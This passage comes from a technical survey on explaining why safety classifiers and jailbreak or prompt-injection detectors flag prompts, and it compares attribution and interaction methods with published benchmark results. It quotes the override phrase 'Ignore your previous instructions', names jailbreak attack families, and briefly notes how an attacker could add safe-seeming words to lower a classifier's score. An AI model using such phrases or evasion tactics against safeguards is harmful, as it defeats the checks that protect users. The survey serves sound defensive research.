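In this formula e′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real prompt. The dot is a dot product, so each token gets one signed number. The scores add up to the prompt's log-odds minus the baseline's, apart from a small error from using a finite number of steps. Fifty steps take fifty forward and backward passes, regardless of the prompt's length.

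The weak point is the baseline, because the scores change with the baseline chosen, and the embeddings between the baseline and the input don't correspond to any text a classifier would receive.

### What each method costs

The table compares the methods on a prompt of nine spans and a prompt of 200 tokens. A gradient pass takes perhaps two or three times as much time and memory as an ordinary call.

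| Method | Access | Calls for d units | 9 spans | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Score | d + 1 | 10 | 201 |
| C-LIME | Score | 10d | 90 | 2,000 |
| L-SHAP, two neighbours each side | Score | Under 9d | 60 | About 1,780 |
| Exact Shapley values | Score | 2ᵈ | 512 | Impossible |
| KernelSHAP | Score | Chosen by the user | Up to 512 | A sample of any size |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Weights | 50 gradient passes | 50 | 50 |
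| Gradient norm | Weights | 1 gradient pass | 1 | 1 |

Nine spans have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, counting the empty one, so 512 classifier calls give exact Shapley values. At 10 milliseconds a call, that takes about five seconds. Twenty spans have over a million subsets and would take almost three hours. For 200 tokens, the number of subsets is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, so the values have to be estimated by sampling. Following one random order of the tokens takes about 200 calls, and averaging over a hundred orders takes about 20,000. Being able to compute exact values is a good reason to divide a prompt into a few spans before trying individual tokens.

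### Why a merged unit needs its own score

Whether token scores can be added up to give a phrase score depends on how the tokens affect one another.

Suppose the log-odds rise by 6 when all three sentences of the earlier request, about a material, a container and combining them, are present, and don't rise otherwise. If the sentences are added one at a time, the last one added gets credit for all 6. Each sentence is last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2.

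Merging the material and container sentences into one unit leaves two units. Each comes last in half of the orderings, so each scores 3. The merged unit scores less than the 4 its two sentences had in total, and the sentence about combining the material and container rises from 2 to 3, even though the text and the classifier haven't changed.

The scores of 3 and 4 are both correct, because Shapley's rule divides credit equally among units that are equally necessary, and merging changes the number of units. Integrated gradients instead gives a group the sum of its members' scores. If the log-odds rose by 6abc, with a, b and c each going from 0 to 1 as the corresponding sentence is moved from the baseline to its real embedding, each sentence would score 2 and the pair would score 4. Leave-one-out gives each sentence 6, which adds up to three times the actual effect, and also gives the merged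 pair 6.

The Shapley value of a phrase has to be calculated with the phrase as a single unit. Adding up its tokens' scores gives the same value only when those tokens have no joint effects with other tokens, or when the effects cancel out. Interaction scores measure these joint effects directly. For the same reason, a sentence's score from one run isn't comparable with a phrase's score from another run that divided the text differently.

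### Building up from tokens

Bottom-up methods work well with gradients, because once every token has a score, scoring the phrases requires no further gradient computation. The user still has to decide whether to add or average the token scores.

Summing token scores favours long units, while averaging them favours short ones. If a ten-token phrase has a score of 0.3 on every token and a two-token phrase has 0.9 on each, the long phrase ranks higher by sum (3.0 against 1.8) and the short one by average (0.9 against 0.3). Gradient norms make the bias of sums worse because they are never negative, so even filler tokens can add to the total.

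ICX360 averages the token scores within each unit. In IBM's tutorial, the phrase-level run on the prompt with a nonsense suffix gave the single word "Provide" a score of 1.64 and the nine-word phrase containing the harmful request a score of 1.06. If these are plain averages and each word is one token, adding the token scores instead would give the longer phrase about 9.6 and rank it above "Provide".

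The problem largely disappears when units have similar lengths. For the three-sentence role-play prompt from IBM's tutorial, Wei and colleagues report scores of 0.190 for the request, 0.152 for the persona and 0.136 for the task. These scores differ from the tutorial's but rank the sentences in the same order. Each sentence has 15 to 18 words, so adding would have produced that order too. The persona's score is 80% of the request's, so a reader who saw only the top sentence would miss how much the model's agreement also depended on the wrapper.

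These scores come from Token Highlighter. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Token Highlighter*, developed it as a defence for chat models as well as an explanation. It relies on the observation that successful jailbreaks often make a model begin its reply by agreeing. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the log-probability that the chat model replies to the prompt with "Sure, I'd like to help you with this."
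2. Compute the gradient of that log-probability with respect to each token's embedding, and use the length of the gradient as the token's score.
3. Select the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens.
4. Multiply the embeddings of those tokens by a number β between 0 and 1, and let the model answer the altered prompt.

Setting β to zero would erase the tokens, while a larger β only weakens them and so does less damage to harmless prompts. Scoring adds one forward and backward pass to the computation normally needed for a reply.

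Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, turned them into jailbreaks with six kinds of attack, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge whether the replies were unsafe. They also measured how useful the models remained, as the rate at which GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of an older model on ordinary questions. The results for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, were as follows:

| Tokens weakened | Attack success | Win rate on ordinary questions |
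|---|---|---|
| None | 0.730 | 0.772 |
| Random tokens | 0.550 | 0.743 |
| Highest-scoring quarter, β = 0.3 | 0.142 | 0.698 |
| Highest-scoring quarter, β = 0.4 | 0.463 | 0.751 |
| Highest-scoring quarter, β = 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.772 |

The most informative comparison is with randomly chosen tokens. Weakening these stopped some attacks, but weakening tokens chosen by gradient stopped many more, so the scores do seem to identify tokens that affect Vicuna's compliance. The effect depends heavily on β, though. The attacks rarely succeeded on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat even without a defense. Token Highlighter reduced attack success on that model from 0.115 to 0.018, and weakening random tokens reduced it to 0.030, so these results provide little evidence either way.

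The defence also worked better against some attacks than others. On Vicuna, attack success fell from 0.890 to 0.010 for AutoDAN and from 0.850 to 0.050 for AIM, an elaborate role-play template. For TAP, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, it fell only from 0.630 to 0.380. The paper gives two averages for Gradient Cuff, the nearest rival defence, so comparisons with rivals need some care. The average is 0.243 in the text but 0.408 in the full table, which matches the table's individual results.

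Token Highlighter always selects a quarter of a prompt's tokens, even if the prompt is harmless. Hu and colleagues found that in ordinary questions and plain harmful requests, the highlights fell on punctuation and words such as "How" and "Please". In their examples with nonsense suffixes, all the highlights fell inside the suffix. A reviewer who sees only the highlighted words of a harmless question can't tell whether its scores are all low, so the explanation should also show the scores.

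### Working down from sentences

MExGen scores the sentences with whichever method the user chooses, splits some of them into phrases or words, and then scores the mixture of sentences and smaller units again. In the experiments with news summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues scaled the sentence scores to between −1 and 1 and split up to three sentences whose absolute scores exceeded a threshold. For C-LIME on the smaller of their two summary models, the threshold was 1/3. For questions about a short passage, they split only the highest-scoring sentence.

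For a prompt with 600 words in 30 sentences, scoring every word with C-LIME would take 6,000 calls, while scoring every sentence takes 300. If three sentences are then split into four phrases each, the mixture has 39 units and takes another 390 calls, for a total of 690. The second run scores each phrase as a unit, so the phrase scores don't have the problem that comes from adding up token scores.

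The saving depends on the first pass picking the right sentences. Because MExGen uses absolute scores, it also splits a sentence that strongly lowers the log-odds, but it skips one whose phrases cancel out. It may also miss repeated content. If an attacker makes the same request in two sentences, leave-one-out may give both a low score, and MExGen will split neither. C-LIME sometimes deletes both in the same copy, which makes this less likely.

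Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how much the model's support for its original output fell. Because the units differed in length, they ranked them by score per token. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the widely used SHAP library, which groups tokens into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. A larger area under the curve means that the method found more influential text:

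| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

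C-LIME had the best or joint best result in four of the five rows. Leave-one-out reached between 86% and 98% of C-LIME's area with about a tenth of the calls, so it is a sensible first method to try. Some of the advantage over PartitionSHAP may come from MExGen's units rather than its scoring. In one comparison, the researchers controlled for the units by giving ordinary LIME the same ones and at least as many calls, and C-LIME still found more influential text.

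They also asked the 88 machine learning practitioners which explanations seemed to describe the model better. Significantly more chose C-LIME than L-SHAP, but the difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP wasn't significant. Participants preferred scores based on the similarity between summaries to scores based on the model's own log-probabilities (54.5% to 35.2% with C-LIME), although log-probabilities had looked like the safer general choice in the automated tests. The participants could judge only plausibility, so the automated results are better evidence of faithfulness.

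### Scoring only the words with content

Another way to reduce computation is to leave some words out of the scoring. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX, which scores only words that carry a lot of meaning, mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It looks them up in ConceptNet, a large database of links between ideas, and prioritizes words with many links. Words such as "the" and "of" stay in the text throughout but never receive a score.

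The scoring resembles a sampled Shapley value. ConceptX removes random groups of these content words, runs the chat model on what is left, and measures how similar each response is to the original one. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it is absent. Some versions replace words with neutral alternatives or antonyms instead of removing them, to keep the sentence grammatical. TokenSHAP, the main method that Amara and colleagues compared it with, samples in much the same way but scores every token.

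To test whether the scores were useful, they took 1,113 short jailbreak prompts, deleted the highest-scoring word from each, and gave the rest to Mistral-7B-Instruct. A separate safety model judged the responses. They repeated this with words chosen in other ways, and also tried Self-Reminder, which deletes nothing but adds an instruction to behave responsibly:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
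| None | 0.463 |
| Delete a random word | 0.383 |
| Delete TokenSHAP's top word | 0.312 |
| Delete ConceptX's top word | 0.242 |
| Delete the word GPT-4o mini blames | 0.233 |
| Self-Reminder | 0.223 |

ConceptX cut attack success by almost half and did clearly better than TokenSHAP. But deleting a random word achieved more than a third of that reduction, even though it could delete words like "the" or "of", which ConceptX never does. Without a test that deletes a random content word, it's hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the scores and how much from targeting nouns and verbs. Using neutral replacements instead of deletion lowered attack success only to 0.281, so keeping the sentence grammatical didn't help here.

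Scoring only content words can miss function words that carry the meaning. In a separate test, Amara and colleagues removed the word each method ranked highest from film reviews and measured how much the sentiment changed. With Gemma-3-4B, the change was 0.333 for TokenSHAP and 0.281 for the version of ConceptX that removes words. The researchers attribute this difference to the model's reliance on words such as "not", "no" and "without". With Mistral, the change was slightly smaller for TokenSHAP (0.236) than for ConceptX (0.247). ConceptX would miss the "n't" in "Don't tell me how to make it". It could also miss much of a stock opening such as "how to", which some safety classifiers are known to react to. Anyone scoring only content words should therefore add negations back in and check stock openings separately.

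### From generators to classifiers

Token Highlighter, MExGen and ConceptX explain models that generate text, which have no single number to explain, so each method constructs one. Token Highlighter uses the probability of an agreeing reply, ConceptX uses the similarity between responses, and MExGen offers several similarity measures as well as the log-probability of the original text. A safety classifier already produces a score, so its log-odds can replace all of these, and the segmentation, sampling and aggregation can stay the same.

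Applying Token Highlighter to a classifier means computing the gradient of the log-odds of "unsafe" instead of the gradient of the agreeing reply. The resulting scores describe the classifier, but they are unsigned, so they don't show whether a token pushed the decision towards "safe" or "unsafe". Integrated gradients would be a better choice if harmless context matters. The published defence results don't apply to the classifier, because they concern a chat model's compliance.

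Classifiers are also easier to explain than models that generate text, because they have only one output. Walker and Ewetz (*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, 2025) point out that a language model performs a classification each time it picks a token, with the whole vocabulary as the possible labels. Any attribution method for classifiers can therefore explain the choice of one token. Explaining a long answer is harder, since each token depends on the tokens the model wrote before it as well as on the prompt.

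A guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe" immediately needs only the single step. If a guard writes out its reasons first, part of the prompt's influence on the label may pass through those reasons, much as in an ordinary generator. Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, tracks that influence. For every token or sentence the model writes, CAGE scores everything that came before, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1. It then multiplies these shares along each path from the prompt to the label and adds the products. Suppose a guard's label gets 10% of its influence directly from a phrase in the prompt and 60% from a written reason, and the reason gets 80% of its own influence from the same phrase. The phrase's total share is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, compared with 0.1 under direct attribution.

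On tasks that required multi-step reasoning, CAGE improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40% on average. Setting negative scores to zero keeps the calculation stable, but it also removes the words that made a prompt look safer. For a false positive like the Python question, the developer needs to see those words too, so signed scores for the label are also worth computing, with the written reasons held fixed.

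## When a phrase does not equal the sum of its words

Suppose a classifier scores the phrase "kill a process", and the two units are "kill" and "process", with "a" left in place. In this invented example, the log-odds of "unsafe" are −3 with neither word, +2 with "kill" alone, −3 with "process" alone and −2 with both. On its own, "kill" raises the log-odds by 5, and "process" doesn't change them. If these effects added up, the log-odds for the phrase would be +2, but they are −2, which is 4 lower.

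That difference of −4 is the interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't add up to. For two units a and b, the formula is

interaction(a, b) = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

which here gives −2 − 2 + 3 − 3 = −4. Interactions are the main theoretical reason to score units larger than words. Without them, anyone could get a phrase's score by adding up the scores of its words.

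### What word scores and phrase scores hide

A word's Shapley value is its average credit over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Kill" gets 5 if added first and 1 if added second, so its value is +3. "Process" gets 0 if added first and −4 if added second, so its value is −2. With two units, each Shapley value equals the unit's effect on its own plus half the interaction.

The word "process" has no effect by itself, and its score of −2 is half of its interaction with "kill". A heat map, which colours each word by its score, would show "kill" in red and "process" in blue, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the classifier treats "process" as a sign of safety.

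A classifier that works differently could produce the same map. Suppose a second classifier gives log-odds of 0 for "kill" alone and −5 for "process" alone, but matches the first when both words are present and when neither is. The Shapley values are again +3 and −2, but the interaction is zero. Here "process" lowers the score by itself, so an attacker might try adding it to unrelated requests.

Scoring the pair as one unit gives +1, the difference between −2 and −3. This correctly shows that the phrase has little effect, but it doesn't show how strongly the classifier reacts to "kill" alone. The probability of "unsafe" is 0.88 with only "kill", compared with 0.12 for the whole phrase. If a user misspells "process" and the classifier doesn't recognise the word, a harmless question could be blocked.

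Leave-one-out gives "kill" +1 and "process" −4, which add up to −3 even though the phrase raises the log-odds by 1. It's more informative to show the effect of each word alone (+5 for "kill" and 0 for "process"), their interaction (−4) and the total (+1), which takes only four calls to the classifier.

### AND evidence and OR evidence

Some evidence counts only when two parts appear together, such as a dangerous material and a question about how to use it. This is AND evidence. With OR evidence, either part is enough, as when a prompt makes the same harmful request twice. The table compares invented examples of both with "kill a process":

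| | AND | OR | "Kill a process" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with neither part | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| First part alone | −3 | +3 | +2 |
| Second part alone | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| Both parts | +3 | +3 | −2 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −4 |
| Shapley values | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and −2 |
| Interaction | +6 | −6 | −4 |

Leave-one-out counts AND evidence twice and misses OR evidence. Shapley values give the right total in both cases but don't distinguish between them. A developer who wants to know which edits would clear a prompt needs that distinction, because removing one part is enough for AND evidence, while OR evidence requires removing both.

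In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) found both patterns when a model described a photo as a dog playing with a basketball. The dog and the ball had a positive interaction, while different parts of the dog had negative ones because they were redundant. A negative interaction can also mean that one word cancels the effect of the other, as in "kill a process", so interpreting it requires knowing each word's separate effect.

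Interactions also depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose two cues each add 3 to log-odds that start at −1. The cues do not interact in log-odds, but the probabilities are 0.27 with neither cue, 0.88 with one and 0.99 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.50. The cues look redundant only because probabilities flatten out near 1.

### More than two units

In a longer prompt, one can measure the interaction between two units with everything else left in place:

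v(all) − v(all except a) − v(all except b) + v(all except both)

Doing this for every pair takes 1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 calls, or 466 for 30 sentences and 20,101 for 200 tokens.

The interaction between two parts of a text depends on the rest of the text. In the earlier example of a request spread over three sentences, the log-odds rose by 6 only when the sentences about a material, a container and combining them were all present. The material and container sentences therefore have an interaction of 6 when the sentence about combining them is present and 0 when it's absent.

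Shapley interaction indices average over such contexts. The original Shapley interaction index gives a pair the score

I(a, b) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · [ v(S with a and b) − v(S with a) − v(S with b) + v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that contains neither a nor b. In the example the score is the average of 0 and 6, which is 3.

Adding these pair scores to the ordinary Shapley values doesn't give the actual change in the classifier's output. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduced a version whose scores do add up, also by averaging over random orders of the units. *Faith-Shap* (2022) keeps this property, but chooses the scores that best reproduce the classifier's output on partial texts. When all three indices may use only single sentences and pairs, they explain the example as follows:

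| Index | Each sentence | Each pair | Total (actual change: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 3 | 6 |

*Faith-Shap* criticizes Shapley-Taylor for putting too much weight on the largest groups allowed, which makes its scores less faithful. This happens in the example, where the squared errors over the six texts with one or two sentences add up to 12 for Shapley-Taylor and 6 for Faith-Shap. But Faith-Shap gives each sentence a score of −1 even though no sentence lowers the log-odds, which could confuse a reviewer. Allowing groups of three would solve the problem here, because both indices would then give the whole 6 to the three sentences together.

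The computation needed to score interactions grows quickly with group size. Thirty sentences have 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and an exact calculation requires evaluating every subset of the text. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods could handle only about 20 units.

### Contextual decomposition and its hierarchical version

Contextual decomposition scores a phrase by following its effect through the model's internal calculations. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed it for LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The method works as follows:

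1. Split every internal vector into β, the part that comes only from the phrase, and γ, everything else.
2. Where the network multiplies two vectors, multiply out the sums. Products of phrase terms go into β, while products that mix the phrase with its surroundings go into γ.
3. For other nonlinear steps, divide the output between the parts by averaging over the orders in which they could be added, much as Shapley's rule does.
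4. Use the final β to calculate the phrase's score.

The interaction between a negation and the words it negates is the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of its two parts. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and the other methods tested treated "favorite" as neutral or negative.

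Murdoch and colleagues also looked at long phrases whose sentiment was the opposite of the review's. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 means complete separation of positive from negative phrases, compared with 0.61 for simple gradients and 0.58 for leave-one-out. These results don't prove the other methods wrong, because the methods measure different things. Deleting "interesting" from "not interesting" can make a sentence less negative, so a negative leave-one-out score correctly describes the effect of the deletion. Contextual decomposition is meant to measure what the phrase contributes by itself.

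One decomposition takes about as much computation as an ordinary call, but it requires access to the weights and a rule for every type of layer. It is also approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that it can wrongly divide credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words.

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended the method to other kinds of network and used it to build a tree. The program starts with single words and repeatedly tries adding a neighbouring word to a group. It gives priority to the additions that raise the group's score most, and continues until it has joined the whole text. The increase in score includes the new word's own effect, so it isn't quite the interaction defined above.

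In one film review that the model wrongly labeled positive, the tree gave "a great ensemble cast" a positive score and a long phrase beginning with "n't lift" a negative one. Both scores were correct, and the error appeared only when the two phrases were joined. A tree for "kill a process" could similarly show +5 for "kill", 0 for "process" and +1 for the whole phrase, so a developer could see that the harm score drops when the words are joined. But the tree only joins neighbours, so it can't isolate a request spread over distant sentences. A developer could use the procedure with any method that scores groups of words, not just contextual decomposition.

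### Sampling and occlusion

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, pointed out that contextual decomposition doesn't fully separate a phrase from its surroundings, because γ still affects how β passes through nonlinear steps. Their alternative, sampling and occlusion, needs only the classifier's score and a language model:

1. Have the language model replace the words around the phrase with other plausible words.
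2. Run the classifier on the result with the phrase present, and again with padding in its place.
3. Repeat with other replacements and average the differences.

When the phrase is "kill", the replacement text around it might mention people, insects or computer programs, so the score reflects the usual effect of "kill" rather than its effect next to "process". Comparing the scores of "kill" and "process" with the score of "kill a process" then shows how the words interact.

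Jin and colleagues replaced up to 10 neighbouring words and took 20 samples, which means 40 classifier calls per phrase. A tree that joins two groups at a time has 39 nodes for a 20-word prompt, so scoring every node takes about 1,560 calls, in addition to generating the samples.

They compared the scores of phrases in film reviews with human ratings of the phrases' sentiment. The model was BERT, an encoder:

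| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.663 |
| A gradient method based on Shapley values | 0.599 |
| Running the model on the phrase alone | 0.489 |
| Replacing the phrase with padding, without sampling | 0.408 |
| Hierarchical contextual decomposition | 0.370 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.307 |

Contextual decomposition did worse than replacing the phrase with padding, which is a reason to test it before using it on encoders like Prompt Guard 2. However, the comparison measures agreement with people, so it is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

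The method may also miss evidence repeated outside the 10 replaced words. For longer texts, Jin and colleagues suggest using Shapley values instead of simple occlusion. On jailbreaks, the quality of the explanation depends heavily on the language model that generates the replacement words. A model trained on ordinary text may produce unrealistic surroundings for a phrase from an elaborate role-play prompt.

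### SPEX and long inputs

SPEX looks for interactions in inputs of up to about 1,000 units without testing every combination. It writes the classifier's score as a sum of terms, one for each group of units. A term adds a fixed amount when an even number of units in its group are present and subtracts the same amount when an odd number are. For a text of two units, the amount for the pair is a quarter of the interaction, so the amount for "kill a process" is −1.

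SPEX assumes that only a few of these terms matter. To find which groups of units have large terms, it masks units in patterns based on an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals. With the paper's settings, SPEX needs about 3,840 × log₂(d) calls to the classifier, where d is the number of units. That is roughly 19,000 calls for 30 sentences and 38,000 for 1,000 words. At 10 milliseconds a call, 38,000 calls take more than six minutes. For 13 units or fewer, running the classifier on every subset takes fewer calls and gives exact values.

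Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. On long inputs, it was up to 20% better than methods that score each unit separately at predicting how models would respond to randomly masked text. In one input of 128 sentences, it picked out the three that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

Another test used a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still got it wrong 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two uses of "trolley", while SPEX found that those two uses interacted with "pulling" and "lever". The researchers say this suggests the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. A safety classifier could make a similar mistake with a harmless prompt that contains several words from a well-known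 jailbreak.

SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and Kang and colleagues warn that reading through the interactions it finds can be slow. Random masks also remove about half of the units on average, so a method that predicts well on these damaged texts may still be inaccurate about small changes to the original prompt. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is a follow-up designed to find important interactions with fewer model calls.

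### Trigger words and false alarms

A good prompt-injection detector needs to account for interactions between words, because suspicious words also have harmless uses. "Ignore" should count for much less in "Can I ignore this warning in my code?" than in "Ignore your previous instructions". *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced the NotInject test set to check whether detectors can distinguish such cases.

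To find trigger words, the researchers compared word frequency rankings in prompt injections and ordinary requests. GPT-4o mini and three people with security expertise then filtered the list. GPT-4o mini wrote harmless sentences containing these words, and the researchers checked them. The final set has 339 prompts, with equal numbers containing one, two and three trigger words.

The table gives the percentage of texts that each system labeled correctly:

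| System | NotInject | Other harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9 | 26.8 | 97.1 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6 | 90.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 90.8 | 79.1 |
| InjecGuard | 87.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 |

PromptGuard, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, classified only three NotInject prompts correctly. But it also flagged almost three quarters of the other harmless texts, so trigger words can't explain all of its errors. The evidence of a trigger-word problem is clearer for ProtectAIv2, whose accuracy was 30 points lower on NotInject than on other harmless texts. Llama Guard 3 classified almost all harmless texts correctly but missed most attacks, so a low false alarm rate doesn't show that a system uses context.

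More recent guards do much better. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that LLaDA-Guard, which is based on a language model that fills in masked text, had no false positives on NotInject. WildGuard had one false positive among the 113 prompts with one trigger word, one among the 113 with two, and three among those with three. Such an increase doesn't prove that the words interact, because prompts with more trigger words would cross the threshold more often even if every word added the same amount to the log-odds.

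Li and Liu trained InjecGuard, a detector they later renamed PIGuard, to avoid these false alarms. After an initial round of training, they ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged was evidence of bias. GPT-4o mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences, each using one to three of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences included.

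Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. Training the existing detector further, instead of training a new one from scratch, raised NotInject accuracy only to 68.1%. The gain may partly come from similarities between the training and test data, since GPT-4o mini wrote the harmless sentences for both using similar instructions.

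Testing tokens one at a time measures v(a), the score of a unit by itself. This takes one call per token and can reveal a word like "kill", but it can't find a phrase that only causes an alarm when its words appear together. The improved accuracy also doesn't show what the retrained detector learned. It might react less to "ignore" in general, or it might still react strongly to the word, with harmless context cancelling the effect. Measuring the four values in the interaction formula before and after retraining would help distinguish these possibilities.

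Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, dealt with a similar problem by using explanations during training. Their BERT classifier often flagged harmless texts that mentioned groups such as Muslims or gay people. They added a penalty proportional to the square of the sampling-and-occlusion score of each group name. The penalty discourages the classifier from relying on the name itself but still lets it learn combinations of the name with hateful context. They tested the classifier on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and on New York Times articles that mentioned the groups without being hateful:

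| Training | F1 score on Gab (%) | News articles labeled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| With the group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| With a weak penalty | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| With a strong penalty | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The F1 score combines the share of hateful posts found with the share of flagged posts that were hateful. Deleting the names prevented many false alarms but made the classifier miss more hate speech. The strong penalty prevented about as many false alarms, with a smaller increase in missed hate speech. The results for the weak penalty are less certain, because accuracy on the news articles varied by about five points between training runs.

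### When the trigger is a style of writing

The detector in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* reacted to instructional phrases such as "here are" even in a refusal. It uses TF-IDF, which gives a word or short phrase more weight if it's frequent in one text but rare in others. Because the detector only adds up weighted features, it can represent an interaction between neighbouring words only if the phrase has its own feature. "Here are" has one, which counts only when the two words appear together.

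The model refused to help with a threatening message, then offered a list of resources introduced by "here are". A reader sees that the refusal changes the meaning of the list. The detector can subtract points for typical refusal wording, but it has no interaction feature that links the refusal to "here are" several sentences later.

Instructional phrases were also unreliable signs of a successful jailbreak. Only 3 of 16 successful responses from one model and 1 of 4 from another contained any of the phrases the researchers checked. These samples are very small, and automatic rules labeled the responses. One rule looked for harmful or instruction-like content, so the detector may have learned from the labels to associate instructions with jailbreaks.

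## Classifiers trained to mark their own evidence

The methods described so far explain classifiers that are already trained. Developers can instead train a classifier to give two outputs, a label for the whole text and a mark on each word that supports the label. The classifier then needs one run per prompt, however many words the prompt has. But training it requires a second set of labels that identify which words are evidence. Even then, the classifier's label may not depend on the words it marks.

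### Where the word labels come from

Researchers studying toxic language first got such labels from people. For HateXplain (2021), annotators marked the words and phrases that led them to call a social media post hateful. SemEval-2021 Toxic Spans, a research competition, provided texts with labels for individual characters. Li, Sheng and colleagues, in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), point out that the texts in these datasets are mostly under 200 words and that relying on human annotators limits the size of such datasets.

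Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, used a language model instead. For each prompt already labelled safe or unsafe, they asked GPT-4o mini why the prompt is considered safe and, separately, why it is considered unsafe, requesting a list of words or phrases each time. One of the two questions always has a false premise, which language models tend to accept, so they used the answers only if GPT-4o mini judged the prompt correctly both times. They then kept only the words that appeared in both lists.

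For the example "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", GPT-4o mini listed "hack into" and "steal personal data" in one answer, and "hack", "steal personal data" and "account" in the other. The final labels were "hack" and "steal personal data".

This procedure produced word labels for 65.7% of the prompts in AEGIS2.0, 66.7% in WildGuardMix and 85.8% in ToxicChat. The first two datasets include many adversarial prompts, while ToxicChat consists of real chatbot prompts, fewer than 7% of them unsafe. Prompts without word labels still helped train the model to predict safe or unsafe. The prompts that GPT-4o mini judged inconsistently are probably the ambiguous ones, so the word labels may cover easy cases better than hard ones.

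### How LEG works

Islam and Surdeanu's classifier, LEG, has an encoder and two small output layers, called heads:

1. The encoder, DeBERTa-v3, converts each token into a vector hᵢ that reflects its context.
2. The word head applies a linear layer to each vector and gives the probability that the token is evidence of harm.
3. The prompt head computes a weighted average of the vectors, v = Σ αᵢhᵢ, and applies another linear layer to get the probability that the prompt is unsafe. The weights αᵢ depend on the tokens and sum to 1.

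The three versions, xs, base and large, have 22, 86 and 304 million parameters. Training minimises a joint loss:

L = L_prompt / (2σ₁²) + L_word / (2σ₂²) + ln σ₁ + ln σ₂

L_prompt measures the errors in the prompt labels, and L_word measures the errors in the word labels. The model learns σ₁ and σ₂ during training. Raising σ₂ gives the word task less weight but increases the ln σ₂ term, so the model can't easily lower its total loss by ignoring either task.

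Both error terms also use word counts from the training data. For each token, Islam and Surdeanu compute

δ = |safe uses − unsafe uses| / (safe uses + unsafe uses)

If a token's label matches its more common use, the training loss multiplies the error on that token by 1 + δ(1 − p)^γ, where p is the model's probability for the correct answer and γ controls how quickly the extra penalty fades as p rises. Suppose "kill" is unsafe in 90 of its 100 uses, so δ is 0.8. With γ = 2, an error counts 1.51 times if p is 0.2, but only 1.002 times if p is 0.95. In "How to kill a computer process?", "kill" is labeled safe, which is its less common use, so δ is set to zero and the error counts once.

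This penalises missing a harmful "kill" more than flagging a harmless one, so it could strengthen the reliance on trigger words that InjecGuard's developers tried to remove. In practice it seems to make little difference. Islam and Surdeanu compared the full loss with a plain version in 36 settings. The full loss did better in 17 of the 24 settings that tested on a different dataset, but in only 5 of the 12 that tested on the same one. More than half of the differences were under one point.

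### Agreement with the word labels

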